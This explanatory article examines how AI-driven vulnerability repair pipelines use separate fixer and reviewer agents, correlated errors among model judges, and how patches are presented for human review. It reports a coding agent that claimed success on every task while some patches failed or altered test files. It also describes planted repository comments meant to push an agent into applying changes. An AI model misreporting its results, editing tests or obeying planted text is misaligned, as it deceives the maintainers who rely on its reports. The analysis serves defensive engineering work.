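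A person may know things that are not in the repository, such as whether any customer sends 64-byte messages, and is responsible for the result. But maintainers have little time, so a pipeline should send them only the disputes that a rule or a test run cannot settle. *spar*, an open-source tool that pairs two coding agents, does this before any work starts. Each agent separately judges whether an issue is worth doing. If both say yes, the program schedules it. If they disagree, the issue waits for a person while the run continues with other issues.

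### The panel in the Claude Security plugin

The Claude Security plugin uses a panel to decide which findings enter its report. According to nikiforovall's reading of the code, three verifiers examine each finding from different angles:

- reachability, meaning whether an attacker's input can get to the faulty line
- impact, meaning what damage would follow
- defences, meaning whether other code already stops the attack

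None of the three verifiers sees the others' votes. Each may confirm the finding only after tracing a complete attack path, with a file and line number for each step. A program then counts the votes and keeps the finding only if all three verifiers voted and at least two confirmed it.

At the plugin's highest effort setting, a finding with only two votes goes to a new panel of three. Each surviving finding then goes to one more agent, which looks for the strongest reason to think it is false.

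The rule about missing votes matters because calls to models sometimes fail. In Song's experiment, 14 of 540 calls to outside models produced no usable review. Five timed out or crashed, and nine returned text that the program could not parse. Song at first scored all 14 as reviews that found nothing. A repair pipeline that did the same would treat a crashed reviewer as one with no objections. Blocking on a missing vote can make the plugin drop a real finding, but it only delays a patch until the reviewer is run again.

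It is unclear whether a panel also reviews patches. According to Anthropic's documentation, one agent, independent of the writer, reviews each patch, but Anthropic says on the plugin's download page that an adversarial "panel of agents" verifies each one. The analysis on nikiforovall lists a patch verifier among the plugin's roles but not how many verifiers examine each patch. Because the documentation is more detailed, one reviewer is the safer assumption for users who have not checked the code of their own version.

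A two-thirds majority would work less well for patches than for findings. Suppose one of three reviewers shows that a 100-byte message still overflows the parser's buffer, but the other two didn't find this attack and vote to accept. A majority vote would accept the patch despite the demonstrated failure. One reproducible failure should be enough to reject a patch, so reviewers should vote only on questions of judgement, such as whether a change is larger than it needs to be.

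### What three votes are worth

Suppose three reviewers each judge a patch wrongly with probability *e*, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

P(majority wrong) = 3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

When each reviewer's error rate *e* is 20 per cent, the panel's majority is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time, just over half as often as a single reviewer.

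Now suppose the reviewers think alike on half of the patches, so that all three are right or all three are wrong. On those patches the panel is no better than one reviewer:

½ × 20% + ½ × 10.4% = 15.2%

Half of the panel's benefit is gone. The effect depends on the voting rule, as these figures for the same three reviewers show:

| Rule | Bad patch accepted, independent errors | Bad patch accepted, half shared | Good patch rejected, independent errors | Good patch rejected, half shared |
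|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Two of three must accept | 10.4% | 15.2% | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| All three must accept | 0.8% | 10.4% | 48.8% | 34.4% |

If all three reviewers must accept a patch, independent reviewers let through 0.8 per cent of bad patches but reject almost half of the good ones. When the reviewers share errors, 10.4 per cent of bad patches get through, 13 times as many. Shared errors therefore do the most harm to teams that require unanimous approval.

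### How often models make the same mistakes

Statisticians express the loss as a number of effective votes. If *n* reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the reviewers always fail on the same cases. In the example above, where the reviewers share half of their judgements, ρ is 0.5 and the three votes are worth 1.5.

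The errors of recent models overlap slightly more than that. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models, though from different companies, counted for only about as much as 1.4 independent votes. The majority was right in 93.3 per cent of cases, hardly more than one model alone. The majority of three equally accurate, independent judges would have been right in about 98 per cent.

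Larger panels do not solve the problem of shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and the last four judges together added only 0.2. On one of the three sets of sentences, the panel got 77.7 per cent right, while its best member got 84.2 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

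When two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Two models that both missed a question picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

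Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. Similarly, a reviewer in a repair pipeline may approve a faulty fix if it would have made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when nine models marked written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even though the researchers compared each model only with models from other developers.

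None of these four studies tested patches, and the models in the two from 2025 are several generations old. Results for code review could be better, because a reviewer can trace values through a program and run it. They could also be worse, because two reviewers can accept the same bad patch without sharing a particular wrong belief, if neither thinks of the input that breaks it.

### Using a different model as the reviewer

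These results weaken the case for a second model but don't eliminate it. The case depends on whether the second model finds faults that another call to the first would miss. Song tested this with the 150 planted errors described earlier. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had written the material, together found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent.

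Some of this gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 items with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The result also varied between runs, and the published comparison uses one of the better runs. Still, sessions of different models shared 37 to 46 per cent of their correct findings, compared with 52 to 62 per cent for two sessions of the same model.

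The advantage did not extend to code. On the ten code samples, Claude's fresh reviews had the highest F1, at 40.7 per cent, against 37.2 for GPT-5.4 with the original request and 29.8 without it. All the outside models did better on the written tutorials. Ten samples of each kind are too few to justify preferring the fixer's model as reviewer, but the results give teams a reason to test reviewers on their own code.

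A different model can also raise false alarms because of gaps in its knowledge. Song's automatic classification, which nobody checked by hand, attributed 9.4 per cent of the outside models' false alarms to such gaps. Most of these were claims that a feature or tool connected with the writer's model did not exist. A reviewer in a repair pipeline might similarly reject a patch because it calls a library function newer than the reviewer's training data. The adjudicator can settle that objection by building the program.

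Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors less than one would expect. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open models was much lower (0.07), but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. A panel of both kinds had 3.8 effective votes, against 1.4 for the three leading models, yet its majority was right slightly less often on the same pairs. The mixed panel did better on a second set, about the safety of answers.

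A reviewer's ability matters as much as its difference from the model that wrote the code. Xiang and colleagues had two models review and rewrite each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's failing programs and broke 5 working ones, while GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's programs and broke 13. Both pairings used different models, but review helped only when the stronger programmer was the reviewer.

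Giving each reviewer a different question, as the plugin does with its verifiers, is a cheaper way to seek variety. The analysis on nikiforovall recommends this over three identical sceptics but gives no measurements. Hossain and colleagues varied the prompts of their open models. On their main set of answer pairs, judges with the same prompt format shared no more errors than judges with different formats. But the prompts changed only how the judges compared the answers, not which faults they looked for.

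A team can measure how much its own reviewers' errors overlap. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples, which for a repair pipeline would be patches whose outcome is known. If two reviewers accept the same bad patches, a second vote adds little, and the team may learn more from a test run.

### Sending a rejected patch back to the fixer

Many pipelines return a rejected patch to the fixer with the reasons and let it try again. This helps when the objection tells the fixer something it did not know. It also gives bad patches more chances. If each bad revision has a 10 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five gets through is

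1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

An accepted patch is more likely to be bad when the fault is hard to fix. Suppose the reviewer accepts every good patch and 10 per cent of the bad ones. If half of the fixer's attempts are good, about 9 per cent of the accepted patches are bad. If only one attempt in ten is good, about 47 per cent are bad. Easy faults are fixed in the early rounds, so those left in the fifth round are mostly hard, and a pass at that point should be trusted less than a pass on the first attempt.

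In practice, attempts are not independent, because the fixer sees the reviewer's feedback on earlier ones. That feedback can help it find the cause of the bug, but it also reveals what the reviewer checks for. If the reviewer rejects a patch for using an early return, the fixer can write the same narrow check in another form. Later patches may therefore be no safer than earlier ones, as in the re-attack experiment.

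*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* describes Kumushi, a repair system in which a program checks each edit by building the project, replaying the proof of concept and running the existing tests. If any check fails, the fixer receives the output and tries again. The run ends when a patch passes all three checks, or after 150 turns.

Kumushi produced a passing patch for 175 of 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The researchers then tried variants of each original attack for 12 hours, and 23 of the patches failed. Three people judged each of the remaining 152 without seeing one another's verdicts, and the majority found that another 23 repaired only a symptom. So 46 of the 175 patches (26 per cent) had passed the loop's checks but were not sound repairs. The researchers did not count how many of these passed on the first attempt, so the results don't show how much the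 retries contributed. They do show that patches need further review after passing the loop's checks.

A limit of 150 turns keeps a run from going on forever, but a fixer could still submit dozens of patches within it, even though some turns may go to reading files. A limit on submissions to the reviewer, perhaps three, is more useful. A program outside both agents should count the submissions and, when none are left, send the finding to a person with the last objection attached. The pipeline must never accept the latest version merely because there are no attempts left.

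Another safeguard is a final reviewer that sees only the finished patch, in a fresh context. It has given the fixer no feedback, so the fixer has had no chance to adapt to its objections. If this reviewer also accepts 10 per cent of bad patches and its errors are independent of the earlier reviewer's, the 41 per cent falls to about 4. If it shares half of its judgements with the earlier reviewer, the figure falls only to about 23, because it has a 55 per cent chance of accepting a bad patch that the earlier reviewer accepted. It therefore helps to make the final reviewer as different as possible, for instance by using another model or giving it a new attack to attempt.

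The final reviewer can serve this purpose only once. If its objections go back to the fixer, it becomes part of the loop, and a new final reviewer or a person needs to check the next version.

### Agents that swap roles

In *spar*, two agents, by default Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, take turns on the same change instead of having fixed roles as fixer and reviewer. On its turn, an agent may write code, review it, or repair a fault it has found. The only restriction is that neither agent reviews its own most recent edit, so a reviewer that repairs something must hand the change back for the other agent to review.

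There is a good case for this arrangement, because a reviewer that has understood a fault has often done most of the work of fixing it. If only the fixer may change the code, the reviewer has to describe the fault in a note, and the fixer has to work it out again, perhaps wrongly. The arrangement also addresses a weakness in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, where the reviewer's rewrite was final. If Claude had been able to review GPT-5.5's rewrites, it might have saved some of the 13 working programs the rewrites broke.

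The tool's documentation gives one example of a fault that Claude missed and Codex caught. A Python pattern for digits also matches digits from other scripts, so the program accepted an Arabic-script digit in a duration. There are no measurements of how often the agents catch such faults or introduce new ones.

To limit how long the exchange lasts, reviewers label each objection, and only those marked as blocking can hold up the change. Each run also has a default limit of three rounds. Each round ends with a repair, so long runs used to finish with unreviewed code. The developers therefore added a closing review by the agent that did not write the latest commit. The program also checks which agent changed the code instead of relying on what the agents report. It undoes any edits made during a review before that review can count as approval, and it warns the user if both agents run on the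 same model.

The rule about the most recent edit is weak because it lets an agent approve a patch that it mostly wrote. Suppose Claude writes a 100-line patch, Codex corrects one line, and Claude approves the result. The rule allows this because Codex made the latest edit, even though Claude wrote the other 99 lines. Codex read those lines, so another agent has seen all of the code. But both agents have now written part of the patch and given feedback on it, so neither can serve as an uninvolved final reviewer.

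*spar* also lets the author of the code refute an objection. The program records the refuted point and presents it to the next reviewer as settled. The reviewer may raise it again only with new evidence, and if it raises the point a second time, a person decides. This prevents endless arguments and protects good code from bad objections. But the author's answer stands until the reviewer finds that evidence. In the parser dispute, the fixer's claim about the terminating zero would stand unless the reviewer came back with new evidence, such as a failing test for a 64-byte message.

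A pipeline can keep the benefits of swapping if it adds a final review by a new agent that took no part in the coding or the argument. This agent compares the whole change with the base commit and receives the disputed points as open questions, without either side's answers.

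## How a patch is shown to the person who decides

After the final reviewer accepts a patch, a person usually still decides whether to merge it. That person may not have written any of the patch and may have dozens more to read, so how the pipeline presents it affects how well they check it.

### A file that changes nothing by itself

Anthropic's *patch* skill produces only text files, which the user applies with a separate tool. A comment planted in the repository might claim that the maintainers had already approved the change and that the agent should apply it, but the skill has no apply option for the comment to trigger.

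This protection is incomplete because the session still needs a file-writing tool to save the patches. Under the skill's instructions, the model should write only in its own output folders, but a model that followed a planted comment could also break that rule. Making the repository read-only for the session would enforce the rule.

The Claude Security plugin allows slightly more. It stores each patch in a folder with the scan report. The user can run `git apply`, or ask Claude to apply the patch and open a pull request. The session can therefore change the code, and the safeguard is that it never applies a patch unasked. Anthropic says the plugin works best in a mode where agents don't stop for permission at each step, which gives the user fewer chances to notice an unwanted change.

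Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, also writes the patch to a file first and leaves the user's working copy untouched, according to OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings*. The user reads the diff, has Codex apply exactly that patch locally, and then starts the verification. Codex replays the original attack, runs the relevant tests, checks that legitimate behaviour still works, and looks for nearby bypasses. Even if these checks pass, the finding stays open until the user has reviewed the results and what remains unproven.

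Anthropic's harness runs its checks before a person sees the patch, so nobody reviews a patch that a replay would have ruled out. The advantage of OpenAI's order is that the user reads the diff before seeing most of the test results, which might otherwise make a careful reading seem unnecessary.

CodeMender, Google's repair agent, writes its changes into the user's working folder. It normally asks first, but Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs* lists an option to approve all writes in advance. The user can still inspect the changes before committing them, but must tell them apart from their own unfinished edits.

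### The note beside the patch

A diff shows which lines changed, but not why they changed or what anyone tested. Developers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complain that AI-written code arrives without a design rationale and that there is no author to ask. A short note can supply some of the missing information if the reader can check each item in it.

| Item | What the reader can check |
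|---|---|
| One finding per patch | Whether every changed line serves the same repair |
| Base commit | Whether the code has changed since the review |
| Root cause, with file and line | Whether the diff repairs that place or only the place where the fault showed |
| Similar code examined | Whether the fixer missed another instance of the mistake |
| Tests run, missing or changed | Whether any test covers the repaired behaviour, and who wrote it |
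| Reviewer's reasons | Whether the lines the reviewer cites support the verdict |
| Out-of-scope changes | Whether the repair needs them |

Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend handling findings separately. If a patch combines five repairs and one of them breaks something, the team has to separate that repair from the other four before undoing it.

For the path traversal in the shop's download function, a note might look like this invented example:

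```text
Finding        F7: path traversal, shop/files.py, line 41
Base commit    4f2a9c81 (shortened here)
Root cause     read_attachment joins a caller's file name to the
               attachments folder without checking the result.
Change         Works out the full path and refuses any file
               outside the folder.
Similar code   read_invoice, line 88: same mistake, also repaired.
               read_logo, line 120: fixed file name, no change.
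Tests          Existing suite: 212 of 212 pass. None of these
               tests downloads an attachment.
               New test, written by the fixer: fails on the old
               code, passes on the new code.
Attack         Original request replayed: blocked.
               No agent attempted a re-attack.
Reviewer       Accepted. Line 44 checks the full path before
               line 46 opens the file.
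Out of scope   The change to read_invoice.
```

The 212 passing tests are limited evidence that the patch is safe because, as the next sentence shows, they would all still pass if customers could no longer download their files. The reader now knows to try a valid download and to look closely at the change to `read_invoice`.

A program should fill in the base commit and the test results, so they don't depend on an agent's account. The root cause and the list of similar code come from the fixer and are only claims. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* warns that people may accept AI-written descriptions unchecked because they look authoritative. In its example, an agent links a change to the wrong issue, the author approves the link, and a later agent assigns reviewers with the wrong expertise. The paper describes this as a risk and does not measure how often it happens. The fixer has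 also read text from the repository, so its explanation could repeat a claim planted there to persuade the human reader.

The note should list new tests separately from changes to old ones. A test that existed before the fix, and that the fixer could not rewrite, is better evidence that the bug is gone than a test the fixer wrote. Anthropic's *give claude a feedback loop* calls such a test proof, which is too strong for any single test. The guide suggests blocking edits to test files during a repair, or rejecting any patch that touches a test. A team using the *patch* skill couldn't follow the second suggestion literally, because the skill tells the fixer to add a test.

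The skill records most of the items in the table, but not the base commit, which a team would have to add. For each patch, its summary page gives the fixer's rationale, the similar code the fixer examined and the bypass it considered, but the note on tests appears only in a separate data file. The page prints the reviewer's reasons only for rejected patches, so someone reading about an accepted patch sees the fixer's arguments for it but not the reviewer's reasoning.

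### Labels for the kind of check

The skill records the kind of check in the `verified` field and the reviewer's verdict in the `review` field. Anthropic calls the harness's four checks the "ladder".

| `verified` | `review` | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| `static_review_only` | ACCEPT | An agent read the diff and accepted it, but nobody ran the code |
| `static_review_only` | REJECT | An agent read the diff and objected, but nobody ran the code |
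| `ladder_passed` | Empty | The patch passed the four checks, but no independent reviewer read it |
| `ladder_failed` | Empty | The patch did not pass the four checks |

A bare "approved" would hide these differences. The login check that still let customers read each other's attachments could receive `static_review_only` and ACCEPT. The parser patch that wrongly refuses 64-byte messages could receive `ladder_passed`. Someone needs to run the first patch with two customer accounts and read the second to see whether it rejects valid messages. If both are labeled "approved", the reader cannot tell which check is missing and may do neither.

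Anthropic advises that programs sort these results by `verified`, not by the verdict. The field's name is unfortunate because the field has a value even for a patch that nobody ran and the reviewer rejected. A script that only checked whether the field was filled in would treat such a patch as verified. A neutral name such as `check_type` would avoid this.

Other tools use similarly broad words. ChatPRD's *Create an AI-Powered Patch and Verification Loop for Security Bugs*, a recipe based on Mozilla's pipeline, counts a patch as successful if the original test case no longer crashes the program, although it then sends the patch to an expert. OpenAI's Codex Security gives each finding a validation status, which shows whether the tool reproduced the fault, but a hurried reader could think it means someone validated the patch.

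A label should also identify who checked the patch. OpenAI describes an automated job in which one Codex run scans a change, writes a fix for every finding and verifies each fix. The team's normal code review is then the first independent check, so the reviewer should not treat "verified" as a second opinion. OpenAI's help page *Codex Security* recommends normal review for the generated patches, along with the company's separate code-review tool.

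### Patches that fail review

The harness lists rejected patches after accepted ones, each with the reviewer's objection and any out-of-scope changes. The plugin withholds rejected patches and gives the user a short explanation.

Listing rejected patches lets a person correct a false rejection. If the *patch* skill's reviewer applied its scope question too literally, a maintainer who saw the diff could quickly spot the error. A flawed patch can still help an engineer write a better one. The team also needs the rejected patches to measure its reviewer, since it can't count false rejections without them.

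Withholding rejected patches saves time and prevents them from being applied by mistake. In the harness, accepted and rejected diffs are both named `patch.diff` and stored in the same kind of folder, so a script that applied every `patch.diff` would apply the rejected ones too. A user with little security experience might also apply a rejected patch because it looks reasonable and nothing better is available.

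The plugin's policy suits people who rely on the tool's judgement, but the full list is more useful to experienced maintainers. A team can serve both groups by showing only the objection to each rejected patch at first and storing the patch itself in a separate folder, with a file extension that the team's scripts ignore.

### How people review AI-written changes

All of this helps only if someone reads the patch. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular repositories. Of these, 20,621 (61 per cent) had no recorded review. Agents alone reviewed another 7,625, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 5,350 (about 16 per cent). Some maintainers probably read changes without leaving a comment, so the share that people read is likely higher. Of the comments people did leave, 28 per cent gave instructions to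 an agent instead of assessing the change.

A long discussion of a pull request does not show that a person looked at it closely, since agents wrote most of the review comments in the study described above. The same caution applies to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), which found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those from people, and concluded that reviewers engage more actively with the agents' pull requests.

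Large patches are harder to read closely. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) measured effort by the number of comments and reviews, and found that larger patches took more effort. The pull requests fell into two groups, those merged at once and those that went through repeated failed revisions. An immediate merge might mean the patch was small and clearly right, or that nobody read it.

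For changes that span several files, *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* proposes three levels of reading: an overview, a level for telling the files apart, and close analysis. The first and last come from earlier research, and developers in the study's workshops added the middle one. The researchers have not yet tested whether fixed levels help or hinder experts. A small repair patch may not need these levels, which is another reason to keep each patch to one finding.

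AI reviewers have not clearly relieved people of this work. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume. This is a correlation, and developers with the most to review may also be the most likely to adopt AI. In the same survey, 46 per cent often worried that relying on AI would make reviews shallower. The developers suggested solutions to the other severe problems they reported, such as imprecise comments, but none for over-reliance.

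Experiments partly support that worry. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor faults but no additional serious ones, and were neither faster nor more confident. The AI reviews had drawn their attention to other parts of the code. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 participants. Those who used an OpenAI coding model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks, yet rated their solutions as more secure. That model is several generations old, and the participants were writing code rather than approving patches. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but their users could still be overconfident.

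### Expert review at Mozilla

Mozilla has had to review unusually many security fixes for its Firefox browser. According to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's releases in April 2026 fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. Others tested the fixes, sorted reports and managed the releases.

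*How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos* (Vo, 2026) describes Mozilla's procedure, based on an interview with Brian Grinstead, an engineer there. One agent finds a bug and a second checks that the attack is genuine. A third proposes a patch, and the system rebuilds Firefox and replays the attack. The patch then goes through Mozilla's usual human review. In one case the agent's patch was correct where it applied, but an experienced engineer noticed that the same check was missing in several related places and expanded the patch into a broader fix.

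In a May article republished by MEXC, a trading platform, Grinstead said that engineers at Mozilla did more than review AI patches. For each of the bugs in question, one engineer wrote the fix and another reviewed it. The team asked AI for a patch each time, but usually could not use the code directly, so the engineer writing the fix used it as a model. "We have not found it to be automatable," Grinstead said.

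The written rules are similar. Mozilla's *Firefox AI Coding Policy* allows contributors to use AI but holds them responsible for every change. They must keep patches small, review all of the code themselves before asking for a colleague's review, and be able to explain it. The colleague's job is to check a person's work rather than unread AI output.

This level of care takes a lot of work. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported that when Anthropic sent Mozilla its first large batch of findings early in 2026, several engineering teams had to help confirm them and write patches. It also noted that many open-source projects have far fewer people. Draft patches now come from outside the project too. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes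 along with 81 findings.

### Reading the diff before the verdict

The harness's summary page puts the reviewer's verdict above the location of the diff, so a person learns that an agent has accepted the patch before opening the diff. This can anchor the person's judgment, as the fixer's explanation can anchor an AI reviewer's.

Direct comparisons of the two orders are hard to find, but *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes two randomised trials that come close. A tool generated patches in response to reviewers' comments on a colleague's code. In the first trial, reviewers saw these patches in full, and reviews took longer because the reviewers felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well. In the second, the patches were collapsed but reviewers could open them, and the slowdown disappeared. The trials did not show whether the display also affected how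 many faults reviewers caught, and they concerned AI patches rather than AI verdicts.

Mozilla's policy requires contributors to review the whole patch themselves and suggests an additional AI review to catch what they missed. Reading the patch before the AI's review would also suit the person who approves a repair. The pipeline could show the finding, the diff and the type of check, ask for a provisional decision, and only then show the AI's verdict and reasons. If the decision and the verdict differ, the person has a specific point to examine.

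The order matters most for accepted patches. A rejection comes with an objection the reader can test, such as a valid message that the parser refuses. An acceptance gives the reader much less to test, because any fault the reviewer missed won't appear in its reasons.

A maintainer with 200 patches can't read them all with equal care and needs a way to choose where to start. The pipeline can sort patches by the severity of the finding and the type of check without revealing the reviewing AI's verdict. It can also hide the verdict for only a sample of patches and compare how often people catch known faults when they see the verdict and when they don't.

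### Applying low-risk fixes automatically

Some teams may prefer to let a program apply minor fixes. The strongest argument for this is that a vulnerability stays open while its patch waits for a reader. Once a fix is public, attackers can also use that time to build an exploit from it. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports an experiment in which a freely available model built working attacks from Firefox's published fixes. Applying minor fixes automatically would also give experts more time for difficult patches. If people approve most small changes without reading them, removing that step loses little protection and makes the lack of review visible.

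It is hard to decide which fixes are low-risk. The severity of a finding is a poor guide, because a minor fault may require a change to the code that checks passwords. So is the number of changed lines, because one wrong character in the parser's limit can leave the overflow open or block valid messages. If an agent assigns the wrong risk level, a bad patch can skip the human review that might have caught it. An attacker could also plant text to make a dangerous change look routine.

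Small error rates also add up. If a team automatically applied 400 fixes a month and 2 per cent were bad, eight bad patches would enter its code each month without anyone reading them. Generated patches for difficult vulnerabilities have failed at rates far higher than 2 per cent.

A program outside both agents could instead decide based on facts it can measure. It might apply a patch only if the patch passed all four checks, left existing tests unchanged and touched no files on a protected list, such as those for login or payments. It could release the patch to a few users first and undo it if errors increased. A patch that weakened security might still cause no visible errors, so people would still need to read a random sample of patches.

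A team can also end up with automatic approval by accident. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the number of approvals a change needs. A project that requires one approval might then merge a patch that only agents had read. Anthropic recommends requiring approval from the code owners, the people named as responsible for that part of the code.

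## What separation has been shown to gain and what it costs

Dividing repair work between agents can help by producing more good patches or by letting fewer bad ones through. People often confuse these effects because either one raises the share of accepted patches that are good. A reviewer that only accepts or rejects patches can't add good ones, and it usually rejects a few good ones along with the bad. The number of good patches grows only if the extra agents help the fixer write better patches, for instance by diagnosing the fault first or by sending back an objection that the fixer can use.

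### Four designs on 19 Java vulnerabilities

Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, asked which design repairs the most faults. Their 19 vulnerabilities came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA held for automatic systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. Each design received the source code, an input that crashed the program, the project's tests and the code change that had introduced the fault. A patch counted as correct if the crash stopped and the tests passed. The four designs were:

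- a fixed workflow, in which a program picks out suspicious functions, asks a model for a patch, tests it and repeats with the error output
- a single agent, which decides for itself when to search, edit and test, using tools built for patching
- a multi-agent system, with separate agents for gathering code, diagnosing the cause, planning the repair, writing the patch, testing it and analysing failures
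- a general-purpose coding agent, Claude Code, with its ordinary tools

| Design | Model | Correct patches | Median tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | GPT-5 | 12 of 19 | 8,000 | 15 min |
| Fixed workflow | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 of 19 | 37,000 | 12 min |
| Single agent | GPT-5 | 12 of 19 | 10,000 | 8 min |
| Single agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 of 19 | 95,000 | 9 min |
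| Multi-agent | GPT-5 | 13 of 19 | 92,000 | 12 min |
| Multi-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 of 19 | 111,000 | 8 min |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 of 19 | 179,000 | 6 min |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token. The medians cover only successful repairs and leave out two vulnerabilities that at most one setup repaired, so each row covers a slightly different set of tasks.

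Claude Code repaired the most vulnerabilities and was typically the fastest, but it also used the most tokens in a typical run. On Sonnet 4.5, however, the single agent used more than two million tokens on each of two repairs, while Claude Code never used more than 367,000.

Dividing the work among several agents produced one more repair than using a single agent when both ran on GPT-5, but five fewer when both ran on Sonnet 4.5. With only 19 tasks, a difference of one means little. The division did help with one hard fault, an endless loop in the Java project ZooKeeper. Claude Code made a change, judged it sufficient and stopped too early. The multi-agent system with GPT-5 repaired the fault, but needed 60 calls to its agents, 586,000 tokens and 53 minutes. Five calls were enough for most of the vulnerabilities it repaired.

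The comparison provides little evidence about independent review. The agents in the multi-agent system read and add to a shared message history, so the agent that tests a patch can see the writer's reasoning. Claude Code also differs from the other designs in its tools and how it plans, so its lead does not show that one agent works better than several.

Claude Code reported success on all 19 vulnerabilities, but when Xu and colleagues ran the tests themselves, they found three cases in which the patched program failed or the agent had modified test files. If the agent had approved its own patches, all three would have been accepted. A program outside the agent caught them without a second model.

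### Choosing among several agents' patches

Xu and colleagues did not read the patches that passed, so some of the 16 may be wrong. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by Team Atlanta, a group at Georgia Tech, suggests how many. The team gave 63 crashes from the same competition to ten combinations of coding tool and model. Each combination had three attempts per crash and received the error output after a failed attempt. Team members then read the patches themselves.

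The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 faults (71 per cent) and the weakest about 36 (57 per cent). Between 20 and 40 per cent of the patches that passed every automated check were wrong, depending on the combination. If the same share of Claude Code's 16 patches in the Java comparison were wrong, 10 to 13 would be correct.

Team Atlanta found 145 such patches and sorted them by what was wrong, placing some in more than one category. The most common problem was a change to the program's normal behaviour, with 55 entries. For example, several agents added a correct check but also an early return that skipped the rest of the function. Another 38 entries were patches that suppressed a symptom, and 28 were guards that were too weak.

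To get better patches, the team next added an agent that only selects among them. For each fault, the selector received patches from several combinations that had passed the automated checks, and picked the one it judged most likely to be correct, with no other guidance. Team Atlanta already knew which patches were good, so it could score the choices without further review. On faults with at least one wrong patch among the candidates, the selector nearly always beat each individual combination, and otherwise tied with the best. Three candidates gave the best result on average. Adding more did not reliably help, and each one increased the cost.

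This is good evidence that a separate judge can increase the number of good patches when it has alternatives to compare. With two patches side by side, the judge can see that one corrects a calculation and the other only enlarges a buffer, whereas a reviewer with a single diff has to imagine the alternative. But this judge must always pick a patch, so it offers no protection when every candidate is wrong. The experiment also never gave it three patches by the same agent, so it is unclear whether the gain came from using different agents or from making more attempts.

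A better fixer can help more than a separate reviewer. In 2025, an older version of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly repaired 33 of the same 63 faults. The best combinations of early 2026 repaired about 12 more without a selector.

### Which role introduced or missed each fault

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) traced bad code back through the agents that handled it. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent systems, four with several roles and three with a single agent. The systems had to write secure versions of insecure code in 85 tasks and repair real vulnerabilities in the other 65. The researchers confirmed 170 silent failures, meaning code that passes the available functional checks but still contains a vulnerability. Of these, 115 came from the systems with several roles.

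For each of the 115, they read the record of the run and noted the earliest role whose output showed the problem:

| Where the fault first appeared | Faults | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|---|
| The planner left a security requirement out of the plan | 31 | Missed it |
| The architect's design left out a protection or made it too weak | 29 | Missed it |
| The architect's design added a new vulnerability | 27 | Missed it |
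| The engineer wrote insecure code | 20 | No reviewer took part |

Of the other eight, six began in the engineer's code and two involved a testing role.

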